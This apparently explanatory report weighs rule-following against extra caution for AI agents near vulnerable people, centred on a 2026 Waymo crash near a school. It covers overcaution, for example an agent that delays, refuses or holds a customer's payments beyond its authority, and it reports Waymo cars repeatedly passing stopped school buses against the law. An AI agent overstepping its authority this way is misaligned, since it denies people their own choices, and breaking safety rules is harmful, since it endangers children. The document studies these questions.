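# Should AI agents be more cautious than the rules require near vulnerable people?

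## What the question asks, and the Santa Monica crash

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as driving a car or sending payments. Laws, company policies and instructions limit what agents may do, and following them is usually enough. But a rule can permit an action that a careful person would still slow down, delay or check first because a child, a frail person or someone in crisis is nearby. How much of this extra care an AI agent should take is an open question. In January 2026, a US safety regulator asked a robotaxi company a version of this question.

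At about 8:30 in the morning on 23 January, a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its preliminary findings on 3 March. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was empty, having just let a passenger out at the stop sign in front of the school. It turned left onto 24th Street and headed north. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing for the stop sign. The girl got out of the right rear door of the last one, moved toward its front and crossed quickly through the gap between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo was going 17 mph. It braked but struck her near its front-right headlight.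 She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

The early accounts differ slightly from this one. In them, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB, using video from a school surveillance camera and the car, found a queue there instead. Santa Monica police also said she had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*.

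The speed limit was 25 mph where the Waymo hit the girl and 15 mph about 40 feet further back, and both stretches were school zones. At 17 mph, the car was 8 mph under the limit at the point of impact and 2 mph over the earlier one. It may have been speeding in the slower zone, and *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, from the local site Santa Monica Next, argues that it probably was. But the NTSB does not make that claim in its preliminary report, and the speeds and distance do not prove it. Covering 40 feet at 17 mph takes roughly 1.6 seconds, and a car can gain 2 mph in a second or less of ordinary acceleration. The Waymo could therefore have left the slower zone at exactly 15 mph and reached 17 before it had to brake.

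### What the regulator asked

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls, opened its own investigation five days after the crash. According to the opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the purpose is to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given its proximity to the school at drop-off time and the presence of young pedestrians and other potential vulnerable road users. A vulnerable road user is a person on the road without a vehicle's protection, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. The document also lists adherence to posted speed limits among the things to examine, so the agency fairly clearly does not think that obeying the speed limit is enough to show appropriate caution. It also plans to examine how the system is supposed to behave in "neighboring areas", not only inside school zones.

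A map and a speed log can show whether the car obeyed the limit, but someone has to judge how much care the situation required to decide whether the car was careful enough. Other children were nearby, a crossing guard was working, and a line of stopped vehicles could hide a small person. NHTSA later pursued the same issue from an engineering perspective, asking Waymo how often its cars had driven through school zones and how they detect and classify school zones, children and groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes these questions but not the answers.

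Waymo's trouble with school buses is a plainer case because its cars broke an existing rule, so the failure is clear without any theory of extra care. State laws forbid drivers to pass a bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing, and Waymo cars have repeatedly done it. NHTSA set out to examine how the company designed its system to comply with these laws and how well the system follows them. The NTSB has a parallel inquiry, and its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the conduct as a violation of Texas law. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, according to the Reuters reporting in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one of them, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Evidently, it is hard to get a driverless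 car to follow even an existing rule about children. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to fix the software, and on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new query into whether the fix had worked, since most of the incidents came after the company said it was complete.

The Santa Monica investigations do not appear to have reached a conclusion. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* page, updated on 20 April 2026, still listed the crash among ongoing cases, and Claims Journal mentioned NHTSA's inquiry in November but reported no outcome. Waymo claims in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car hit the girl at a much lower speed than an attentive human driver would have. No official body has yet endorsed or rejected that claim. Until one does, the crash illustrates the question well but is poor evidence for either answer.

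### Compliance and extra caution

Compliance means doing nothing that the applicable law, policy or instruction forbids. Extra caution means taking a precaution that no specific rule demands, such as driving below the speed limit, leaving more room, waiting a day, choosing a version of the action that can be undone, or asking a human before taking a step the agent already has permission to take. Extra caution stays within the rules, so breaking a rule to protect somebody, for example by swerving across a solid line, doesn't count.

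The word "specific" in that definition matters because people also have general legal duties beyond posted limits and written policies, above all the duty to take reasonable care not to injure others. A court may find that this duty required a driver to go slower than any sign did. The driver would then have broken no specific rule but still fallen short of the law, so the line between compliance and extra caution is less clear than the two definitions suggest.

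It is also hard to tell from an agent's behaviour whether it is being extra cautious. The Waymo's speed that morning, 17 mph where the law allowed 25, has two possible explanations. Its software may have kept its speed down because of the school, the hour and the queue. Or the car may have just turned left and still been accelerating, in which case it would have been going 17 mph past an empty lot too.

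### Who counts as vulnerable

A vulnerable person here is someone more likely to be harmed, or less able to protect themselves, than the typical person the rule-makers had in mind. The definition is deliberately relative. A 25 mph speed limit may be sensible for a street where pedestrians look before they step out, but a nine-year-old hurrying to school may not look.

People can be vulnerable in several ways. Some are physically fragile, so a fall that would only bruise a student could break their hip. Others have limited judgment because they are very young or have dementia. Even clear-headed adults may depend on a carer, a medical device or a monthly payment, and be in danger within hours if it stops. And anyone can be vulnerable for a while, such as when grieving or intoxicated, and agree to things or get into situations they would normally avoid. Birth certificates and medical files don't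 record these temporary states, which may be over by the next morning.

Road safety has mostly worked with a simpler idea, the vulnerable road user, a category that Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) trace in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*. It covers people "unprotected by an outside shield", who are therefore at greater risk in any collision. The category is useful because these people made up about a fifth of US motor vehicle deaths in 2021, just over 8,500, and because a camera can usually tell whether someone is inside a vehicle. But it groups a fit adult cyclist with a small child, and it leaves out everyone inside a car.

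Mukherjee and colleagues object that a label of this kind treats vulnerability as a fixed trait of a person, and they connect it to an older dispute in research ethics. The Belmont Report, a 1978 US government document on protecting people in experiments, classed whole groups as vulnerable. Critics replied that this stigmatises the groups and ignores circumstances. Some proposed that everyone is vulnerable because they are human, but others answered that a description true of everyone can't be used to direct protection to the people who most need it. The bioethicist Florencia Luna proposed thinking of vulnerability as layers that a situation, a relationship or an environment can add or remove.

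The Santa Monica girl's case is a fair test of the two approaches. Her label, pedestrian, is the same every day. On Luna's view, several layers of vulnerability applied that morning: she was nine, she was moving fast, and a line of vehicles hid her from traffic. Most of them would not have applied if she had been holding a parent's hand on the same street on a Sunday, when it was empty. Luna's view seems to describe the danger she was in much better, but it is also far harder to build into an agent, because software can look up or detect a label, while identifying layers requires judging a whole scene.

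Another drawback of the layered view is that it can extend to too many people. Mukherjee and colleagues apply it to drivers who supervise partly automated cars, arguing that these drivers carry the legal responsibility without the training, information or control to match it. The argument is reasonable, but if ordinary motorists qualify as vulnerable, a great many people will qualify in some way at some point in the day, and an agent that took extra care with all of them would just be slower.

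The same paper quotes a 1985 remark by the philosopher Robert Goodin that helps explain why vulnerability gives anyone a reason to act. Goodin wrote that to call someone vulnerable implies that the harm "is not predetermined". Caution can't help someone who is already beyond saving, but the outcome for a vulnerable person is still open and may depend partly on what the agent does next.

### Where the vulnerable person stands

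The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The principal and the user are often the same person, as when someone has an agent book a flight for them. But when a bank provides an agent to its customers, the bank is the principal and the customer is the user. A third party is someone affected by the agent's action who is neither its principal nor its user.

A vulnerable person can be the agent's user. Mukherjee and colleagues recount the case of Max Paul Franklin, who had Tesla's Full Self-Driving software take him 13 miles to a veterans' hospital while he was having a heart attack. He was about as vulnerable as a user can be, and a car that responded by driving very slowly would have made things worse for him. Users have an advantage because they can usually speak to the agent and correct it if it has misjudged them. For the same reason, extra caution toward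 a user can easily interfere with a choice that was theirs to make.

The vulnerable person may instead be the target of the task. Suppose an energy supplier's agent has authority to disconnect households that have not paid, and it reaches an account on which someone has noted a home ventilator. The note gives the agent some evidence that a person there is vulnerable, but the supplier's policy permits the disconnection. The supplier, as the agent's principal, wants a disconnection that the person on the ventilator would very much like to prevent, so any delay for that person's sake costs the supplier money.

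The girl in Santa Monica was in neither position because she was a bystander. The car's task had nothing to do with her, she had agreed to nothing, and nobody could ask her what she was about to do. The car could get information about her only from its sensors once she came into view, or from the street itself before that. The car was empty, so going more slowly on that block would have delayed only Waymo and anyone behind the car, by a few seconds. Those delays would add up across a whole fleet that passes schools all day.

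Bystanders and the targets of a task are both third parties, but they need different things from an agent. An agent that handles accounts can stop and refer the ventilator household to a person. A car that first sees a child from a few yards away can't do that, so it needs to have been cautious before it saw her.

### Two answers

One answer is that an AI agent should follow the rules, and people should improve them where they prove too weak. William Riggs, who directs an initiative on autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, came close to this view after the crash. The vehicles "are driving based on the rules of the road that we give them", Riggs said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, and they follow the speed limit, unlike many humans in a school zone. On this view, if 17 mph was too fast beside that queue,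 the 15 mph zone ended too soon. The city can extend the zone, and every driver on the street, human or AI, will have to slow down.

The other answer is that agents should take more care around more vulnerable people, within what the rules permit. The danger to a child was much the same on both sides of the point where the speed limit changed. Whoever chose that point could not have known that five vehicles would be waiting on a particular Friday, but a driver at the scene could see them. Better rules would help, but they would still not cover every situation.

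The two answers are closer than they look. A supporter of rules can write one that requires slowing to 10 mph when children are present, and an agent would need to recognise children to follow it, which is the same ability the other side relies on. The two sides disagree mostly about whether a rule-maker should make the judgment in advance and in public, or the agent should make it on the spot.

That disagreement depends on several factual ones. If agents cannot reliably tell who is vulnerable, they will take extra care with the wrong people. Extra care may also become over-caution, which does more harm than it prevents, through needless refusals, delays and patronising treatment of people who never asked for protection. It is also unclear whether developers can train an agent to take extra care where it matters without making it too cautious everywhere else. And a regulator can check a car's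 speed against a sign, but nobody has an equally simple way to check that an agent slowed down because of the child.

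## The case for keeping to the rules and improving them

People can want AI agents to keep to the rules and still think the rules are inadequate. They can accept, for example, that 25 mph is too fast beside a queue of cars outside a school. They object only to an agent fixing that by setting its own standard, when the people responsible for the limit could lower it.

### Who decides how much care is enough

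A council already considers safety when it sets a speed limit. If it posts 25 mph on a residential street, it knows that 15 would injure fewer people and 5 would injure almost nobody. It picks 25 because people also need to get to work, and buses and delivery vans use the street too. A company that then programs its robotaxis to drive at 12 because lower speeds are safer is counting safety twice.

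This argument works best where the rule-maker thought about the situation in question. A council that set its speed limit for ordinary traffic may never have considered children hidden behind a line of stopped cars. But someone who favours rules can reply that the council should then consider that case, rather than leave it to a car company.

The scale of software strengthens this point. A driver who crawls past a playground makes a personal choice. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, point out that human drivers settle such trade-offs case by case, while developers have to encode them across every vehicle. A company that programs thousands of cars to drive at half the limit near playgrounds has in effect set a new speed limit, without a public vote, for everyone stuck behind them.

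Agents that work in software raise the same issue. Suppose a bank's agent is allowed to send customers' payments of up to $2,000, and it starts holding payments for a day when a customer's messages seem confused. The bank might well want a hold like that, but the bank should decide, because it knows how a late rent payment can harm a tenant and it answers to a regulator and its customers for the policy. It authorized the agent to send payments, not to judge which customers are fit to spend their own money.

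### Predictable behaviour

Road users stay safe partly by correctly predicting what others will do, and traffic rules make that easier. Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving, twelve from universities and six from industry, and several valued rule-following for this reason. When a car behaves as the rules lead people to expect, others are less likely to hesitate or misread it. One specialist warned that needless stops and excessive yielding disrupt traffic and frustrate other drivers, and another said that a car that prioritized zero risk might not move at all.

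Extra caution can also mislead pedestrians. One of the specialists noted that they may take a slowing car as an invitation to cross. If a car slows for a child standing safely on the sidewalk, the child may step out in front of a driver in the next lane who has not slowed.

Still, the argument is stronger against irregular caution than against caution in general. A car that slows down outside every school at drop-off time is just as predictable as one that doesn't, once local people have seen it a few times. An agent is harder to predict when it slows for reasons that nobody else on the road can see.

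Few of the specialists in the same interviews favoured strict compliance. The researchers showed them a video in which an automated car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A double yellow line forbids passing, the opposite lane is empty, and the passenger has a meeting to get to. Only one specialist, who had a background in law, said outright that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several others thought it should cross the line, because staying behind would hold up traffic, annoy the passenger or create other risks. The researchers found the 18 participants through their own networks and referrals, so the study is better evidence that these views exist than of how common they are.

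Even the views of the specialists who would cross the line give some support to the defenders of rules. The exception they wanted would let the car go faster. A developer could respond by letting an agent depart from normal driving only to take more care. But the specialists also disagreed about which choice was more careful. Some saw following the cyclist as the low-risk choice, while others said a cyclist may find it stressful to have a car close behind. A developer told only to take more care around cyclists could not tell from these interviews whether the car should hang back or pass.

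### Standards that nobody wrote down

One specialist in the study wanted automated cars to log incidents such as running a red light, so that the public could hold someone to account. That works because everyone knows what a red light requires. A log is much less useful if a car is supposed to be "more careful than usual" near vulnerable people and nobody has written down what that means.

An unwritten standard may also protect people unequally. If an agent recognises small children better in daylight than at dusk, the children it recognises get extra care and the others get only what the rule requires. The bank customer whose payment the agent held can't find out what made her messages look confused, or whether the agent would have treated a younger customer's typing mistakes the same way. If the bank had written a rule instead, such as a one-day hold on any payment above a certain amount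 to a new recipient, she could read it and complain about it.

Writing assumptions down also helps developers correct them. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Developers might reasonably assume that an adult who wants to cross outside the marked area will wait for the car to pass. A child might walk out anyway, thinking the right of way extends beyond the markings. Developers who have recorded the assumption can check whether it holds for a six-year-old and change it if it doesn't. If a neural network has learned the same assumption from driving data, they have no written statement of it to check.

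Salem and colleagues note that an engineering standard, IEEE 2846-2022, lists the minimum assumptions that safety models for automated vehicles should consider. These assumptions concern how things move, and the standard leaves it to regulators or manufacturers to refine them. So even the written standard is unfinished, and it doesn't automatically account for children.

A developer who favours extra care could also specify when an agent must slow down and by how much, but this would then be a rule.

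### Careful driving as a set of formulas

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed by the driver-assistance company Mobileye, is an ambitious attempt to put careful driving in writing. The legal duty of care requires people to take reasonable care but doesn't specify how much that is. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) turns one interpretation of that duty into mathematics. The introduction *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes the method as breaking safety into "concrete and checkable conditions".

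The model's five basic rules require a vehicle not to hit the car in front and not to cut in recklessly. It must also treat the right of way as something other people give it, be careful where it can't see far, and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another one.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted these rules to match how people understand careful driving, but they also wanted cars to be useful. A driver who prepared for everything others might do could never join a highway, so the model allows some reasonable assumptions about other people. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, summarizes it as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. The line between aggressive and assertive driving depends on what a society accepts. This fits the argument from authority well, because a society can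 settle that line in public.

The rule about the car in front shows how the method works. Suppose that car suddenly brakes as hard as anyone would reasonably expect. The car behind needs a moment to react, and in the worst case it is still speeding up during that moment. Then it brakes too, perhaps more gently. The safe following distance is the gap that just prevents a collision:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

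Here v is the speed of the rear car, u is the speed of the front car, and t is the reaction time. The greatest acceleration the rear car might apply during that time is a. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, and B is the hardest braking expected from the front car. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose one car is following another, both travelling at 11 metres per second, or about 25 mph. The model does not set the other values, so this example assumes a reaction time of half a second, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking rates of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front one. The rear car covers 5.75 metres while reacting and another 18 while braking. The front car stops in about 7.6 metres. The safe gap is therefore 5.75 + 18 − 7.6, or roughly 16 metres.

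A higher value of B makes the rear car more cautious. At the extreme, it assumes the car ahead could stop instantly, and the gap in this example grows to almost 24 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think this setting would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They argue that regulators should choose the values, and they would allow different ones for wet or icy roads. Because the amount of caution is then a number, a public body can debate it and an inspector can check it.

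They also prove that if all road users follow the rules, no collisions will occur. The proof holds only while people behave as the model assumes. If the car in front brakes harder than the assumed maximum, B, the guarantee no longer applies.

Engineers can put formulas like these around a system that learned to drive from data. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard that reads the scene, calculates a limit on the car's controls for each of five rules, and enforces all five limits at once without changing the learned system. One limit comes from the RSS stopping distance.

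#### People the car cannot see

RSS also has a rule for limited visibility, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say has to deal with cases such as a child hidden behind a parked car. Under this rule, a car must act as though any hidden spot might contain a road user moving at any possible speed, unless that would mean preparing for behaviour the model classes as unreasonable. At a blind junction, for example, the car has to edge forward slowly enough to be safe from a hidden vehicle travelling at up to an assumed top speed.

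A written rule can require an agent to be cautious toward people it has never seen, even when it doesn't know whether they are vulnerable or even exist.

The 2017 version is much less cautious about the child, which is a serious gap in a model meant to capture reasonable care. It lets a car drive as if no hidden pedestrian will suddenly enter its path, just as it lets a car pass a parked bus without slowing much. A car following that version could drive past a line of stopped vehicles outside a school without allowing for a child who runs out between them.

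A defender of RSS can point out that the assumption is published, so critics can find it. It can also be adjusted, because the model's limits on hidden road users' speed depend on location and other conditions. A regulator could require cars near schools at drop-off time to assume that a hidden pedestrian may run out, and the rest of the model would then force them to slow down.

The numbers for visible pedestrians could change in the same way. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian standing on a residential road gets a protected circle with a radius of 50 centimetres, calculated from a half-second delay and modest acceleration. The radius is the same for a four-year-old and a forty-year-old. A regulator could set a larger circle for young children, or give everyone the larger one so that cars don't have to tell children from adults.

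### Stricter rules and fixed limits

Where existing rules protect people too little, a legislator or company can add a fixed limit, a restriction set in advance that leaves nothing to the agent's judgment. Reduced-speed school zones are a familiar example. California's Vehicle Code lets cities post 15 mph within 500 feet of a school on some two-lane streets, and 25 mph between 500 and 1,000 feet. If the sign gives fixed hours, a driverless car can comply using a map and a clock, so the limit also protects children the car doesn't detect.

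Companies can also apply a new limit to a fleet of driverless cars much faster than human drivers change their habits. William Riggs, who came close to the rule-keeping view after the Santa Monica crash, told KQED that companies can issue patches as the fleet learns, so it "shouldn't repeat the same error twice". Waymo's continuing trouble with school buses suggests that this isn't always so easy, but a company that finds a fault in its software can at least try to correct every car at once.

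#### The EU and California

Legislators have also begun to write protections for vulnerable people into AI law. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or particular social or economic situation. It covers systems that materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

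This ban leaves a lot to interpretation, though it sounds like a fixed limit. Someone has to decide what counts as exploiting a vulnerability and how much harm is significant. The ban covers systems that distort people's behaviour whether or not the company intended it, but it applies only to people whose behaviour the system influences. It wouldn't protect a child whom a car fails to allow for, and it probably wouldn't protect a ventilator user whose electricity an agent cuts off, because neither harm comes from changing what the victim does.

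California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is more specific. It applies to companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs. They mostly talk rather than act, so many are not AI agents in the sense used here, but their regulators face the same choice between rules and judgment. Operators must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours of continued use that it is not human and that they should take a break.

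The three-hour reminder is a fixed limit that anyone can test with a clock. But the crisis protocol depends on the software recognising that a user is talking about suicide, and people in that state don't always say so plainly. Even a detailed law therefore relies on the agent's ability to judge a person's state of mind. The law does, though, require the operator to publish details of its protocol and, from July 2027, to report each year how many crisis referrals it made. These requirements would be absent if everything were left to the agent.

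#### Utah's AI prescriber

Utah has gone furthest in limiting an agent's room for judgment. In autumn 2026, the health company Nolla began a pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system examines facial images and structured clinical data, then chooses from pre-approved treatment pathways. It can prescribe only topical drugs and doesn't treat severe acne.

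A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards. After that, physicians check a sample each week. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. That is a high figure, but clinicians still disagreed with some recommendations, so it makes sense to start with drugs for which mistakes usually do little harm.

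The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each of the state's agreements spells out what the AI may not do, so that this is not "left to anyone's judgment in the moment". The pilots have excluded controlled substances, emergency care and patients in unstable condition. The office is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, so it takes vulnerability into account before the agent is used with any patients.

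The agreements also require a typical form of extra caution. The AI must stop and pass the patient to a person when a case goes beyond what it may handle. Triggers in the prescribing pilots include signs of a worsening condition and a mismatch in the patient's records, and patients can ask for a human without giving a reason. Companies must treat these handovers as the tool working correctly. However, one trigger is "a safety concern of any kind", which is very open-ended. The office seems to have found that even a narrow list needs a general instruction to be careful.

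Nolla's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), limits it to the services in its approved proposal and requires any amendment to be in writing and signed by every party. The company's terms of service can't disclaim liability for physical harm from the AI's output. The state may not have authority over everything the pilot does, however. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review, which a state agreement can't waive.

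### People just beyond the limit

The main objection to fixed limits is that people just outside them may also be at risk. In Santa Monica, the 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet before the place where the car hit the girl. California's reminder protects users the operator knows are minors, so a 14-year-old who has convinced the operator that she is 20 may never see it. The EU's list includes age and disability but not grief, which can make a person easy to exploit for months. Nolla's age limit keeps out teenagers, but a pregnant adult, for whom some acne creams are unsuitable, needs another rule to protect her.

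A good reply is that an agent's own judgment has cutoffs too. Suppose a car takes extra care whenever its software estimates at least a 70% chance that someone ahead is a child. A child for whom the estimate is 69% gets no extra care, just like the girl past the end of the school zone. But residents can see where a school zone ends and ask the city to extend it, while the 70% threshold may be known only to the company, or to nobody if the system learned it from data.

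Utah shows that officials can change a limit fairly quickly. Before Nolla, the state had allowed another company, Doctronic, to use AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending that pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce defended the state's agreements in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), calling each one "a controlled test".

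The terms did change, however. Doctronic could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but under the revised terms each group of medications has to reach 250 separately. Under the original terms, a company could have built up its record on common drugs and then applied the lighter review to ones it had barely tested. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also reports that butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, came off the list. These changes are public, but it is unclear whether the board's letter prompted them.

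Making a limit stricter has drawbacks. A longer school zone slows every driver on the extra stretch, even when no child is near, and a shorter drug list sends more patients to wait for a doctor. A rule-maker can at least weigh these drawbacks against the injuries prevented, because everyone under the rule gets the same treatment.

The reply is weaker on timing, because officials can correct a limit only after they learn that it is wrong, and they often learn this because someone got hurt. Good reporting helps. Utah requires monthly reports from the companies in its pilots and checks the key figures itself. With self-driving cars, the public depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Riggs, who is sympathetic to rule-following cars, told KQED that Waymo had not been very open with its data in the months before the crash.

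Rule-makers also can't map every danger, and they couldn't have mapped the queue in Santa Monica. But they can write a rule that applies wherever a dangerous condition occurs, for example by capping speed beside any line of stopped vehicles near a school at drop-off time. That rule would have applied on both sides of the 15 mph sign, and a car could follow it by detecting the stopped vehicles, which are much easier to see than a nine-year-old behind one of them.

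## The case for extra care on the road

A speed cap beside stopped vehicles near a school would formalize a habit that driving instructors already teach as part of defensive driving. Defensive driving is the most developed method for protecting people a driver hasn't seen yet, and several countries expect it of human drivers. Supporters of extra care argue that a driverless car should meet the same expectation.

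### Slowing down before there is anyone to see

A defensive driver looks for signs of people who are still out of sight. A child often follows a ball into the road. Feet showing under a parked van, or a line of cars outside a school at half past eight, mean that someone may step out. The driver slows down before reaching the spot, rests a foot over the brake pedal and steers a little wide.

Covering the brake, which means holding a foot over the pedal, shortens the driver's reaction time, though this matters less for a driverless car. Steering wide means that a person who steps into the road has further to go before reaching the car's path. Slowing down helps most because the car covers less ground while the driver reacts and then needs less room to brake, since braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second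 squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, needs about 13 metres to stop from 25 mph, a little over 7 from 17 mph, and about 3 from 9 mph.

The clues can also come from people the driver can already see. *SENSE-VAD* (2026), a benchmark for spotting unusual events in driving video, describes a clip in which a scooter rider ahead of a commercial driverless car drifts toward the curb, loses balance and falls into the road. The car swerved into the next lane and missed the rider, but an attentive human might have slowed and dropped back when the drifting began, making the swerve unnecessary. For the same reason, the benchmark has a category for a child moving away from a guardian. This is one clip with a known ending, though, and plenty of riders wobble without falling, so a car that braked for every wobble would often brake unnecessarily.

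Developers can program this kind of caution. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes an expert driver, a set of hand-written rules that shows a learning system what to do when an object could hide a pedestrian. The expert brakes gently to 4 metres per second, about 9 mph, before its front bumper reaches the object, and holds that speed while approaching the hidden area. From 25 mph, it would have to begin slowing about 27 metres ahead. Each scene with a pedestrian has a matched control, and the expert drives both identically until the pedestrian emerges because it can't tell them apart before then. Like the RSS rule for blind junctions, this caution doesn't depend on recognising a vulnerable person.

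Simulations suggest that the extra time can prevent many collisions. *OnCue* (2026) describes tests in which a road user comes out from behind something and the planner, the software that chooses a car's path and speed, has one, two or three seconds to respond. One planner hit cyclists in 59.1% of cases when it had one second and 5.5% when it had three. *OnCue* also compares two versions of a standard driving formula, one adjusted for hidden areas and the other simply more conservative. The conservative version had fewer collisions with every class of road user, but it made less progress in the tests involving other vehicles.

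### What road codes already ask for

Many road rules are not numbers on signs, though people who want agents to keep to the rules sometimes write as if they mostly were. Britain's Highway Code has a group of rules about the people most at risk on the road. Under Rule 204, which lists them, drivers should be particularly aware of children, older adults and disabled people. Under Rule 205, drivers should choose a speed that allows for pedestrians, especially children, stepping into the road unexpectedly.

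The next three rules appear in the High Court's judgment in *Jessica Rose Gadsby v Julie Hayes (formerly Emms)* (2024), about a 12-year-old who was hit by a car on her way home from school. Under rule 206, drivers should go carefully and slowly in crowded shopping streets and residential areas. Rule 207 covers children and older pedestrians, who may misjudge a car's speed and step out in front of it. Under rule 208, the closest to the Santa Monica case, drivers near schools should "drive slowly and be particularly aware of young cyclists and pedestrians". Where an amber light is flashing below a school sign, they should go very slowly until they are clear of the area.

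None of these rules specifies a speed. Drivers have to judge what "slowly" means on a particular street, which is also what a supporter of extra care would have them do.

Rule H1, which the government added in 2022, gives a reason for the other rules: people in charge of vehicles that can do the most harm have the greatest responsibility to reduce the danger they pose. Pedestrians still have to look after their own safety. In international law, Article 7(3) of the amended 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic similarly obliges drivers to take extra care around the most vulnerable road users, especially children, elderly people and disabled people.

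Germany has gone further. Section 3(2a) of its road traffic regulations, which are binding law, requires drivers to avoid any danger to children, older people and people in need of help, including by slowing down and being ready to brake. A driver who passes a group of small children at exactly the posted limit may therefore be breaking the law. Much of what this report calls defensive driving is legally required in Germany.

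The United States never joined the Vienna Convention, and the British and German provisions don't apply in Santa Monica. But California's basic speed law forbids driving faster than is reasonable or prudent in the conditions, even below the posted limit. So a car going 17 mph in a 25 mph zone is not necessarily driving legally.

These provisions weaken the claim that developers would be inventing the idea of care beyond a posted limit, since legislatures and ministries have asked for it for decades. But they give developers very little guidance. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) translated some of the Highway Code's rules on junctions into logic that a program can apply. Rules containing the word "MUST" restate the law, and one such as stopping behind the line at a stop sign translates fairly directly. Most of the others describe how a good driver behaves, in phrases such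 as "take extra care". Human drivers can roughly interpret such phrases, but Sartor and colleagues warn against assuming that an automated vehicle can.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain has tried to handle this by comparing the car with a human driver. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State can authorise a self-driving vehicle only if it can drive itself both safely and legally, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Parliament evidently did not think that driving legally guaranteed driving safely. A statement of safety principles will guide the decision, and the Act requires its writers to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

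According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, that phrase was already the legal benchmark for deciding whether a human is driving safely. It is a good deal more demanding than "average", because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or late for work.

The principles are still a draft, which the government opened for consultation in June 2026. According to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, there are ten proposed principles and the consultation closes on 9 September. The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expects the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027. The UK government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* groups the behaviours behind the draft under five themes, including obeying traffic rules and, separately,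 "hazard anticipation, perception and reaction". The transport technology body ITS UK supports the draft, and its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) lists protecting vulnerable road users among its key areas.

If the final version of the British test still includes anticipation, a company could not pass just by showing that its car brakes quickly once a child appears. It is less clear how anyone would measure anticipation, and an earlier attempt to describe careful driving in equations had problems. UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane-keeping systems on highways, includes two mathematical models of a "competent and careful" driver that regulators can use to judge whether a human could have prevented a given crash. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38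 real near-crashes in which another car cut in abruptly and the human driver braked in time.

The first model uses fixed thresholds. It registers a cut-in only when the other car has moved more than 37.5 centimetres from the middle of its lane, and after a delay of 1.15 seconds it brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. It generally braked later than the real drivers had, and it crashed in three of the 38 cases. The second model is designed to anticipate danger and brakes in proportion to the risk. It braked much earlier than the humans, and Olleja and colleagues concluded that it seemed overly careful, perhaps because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements.

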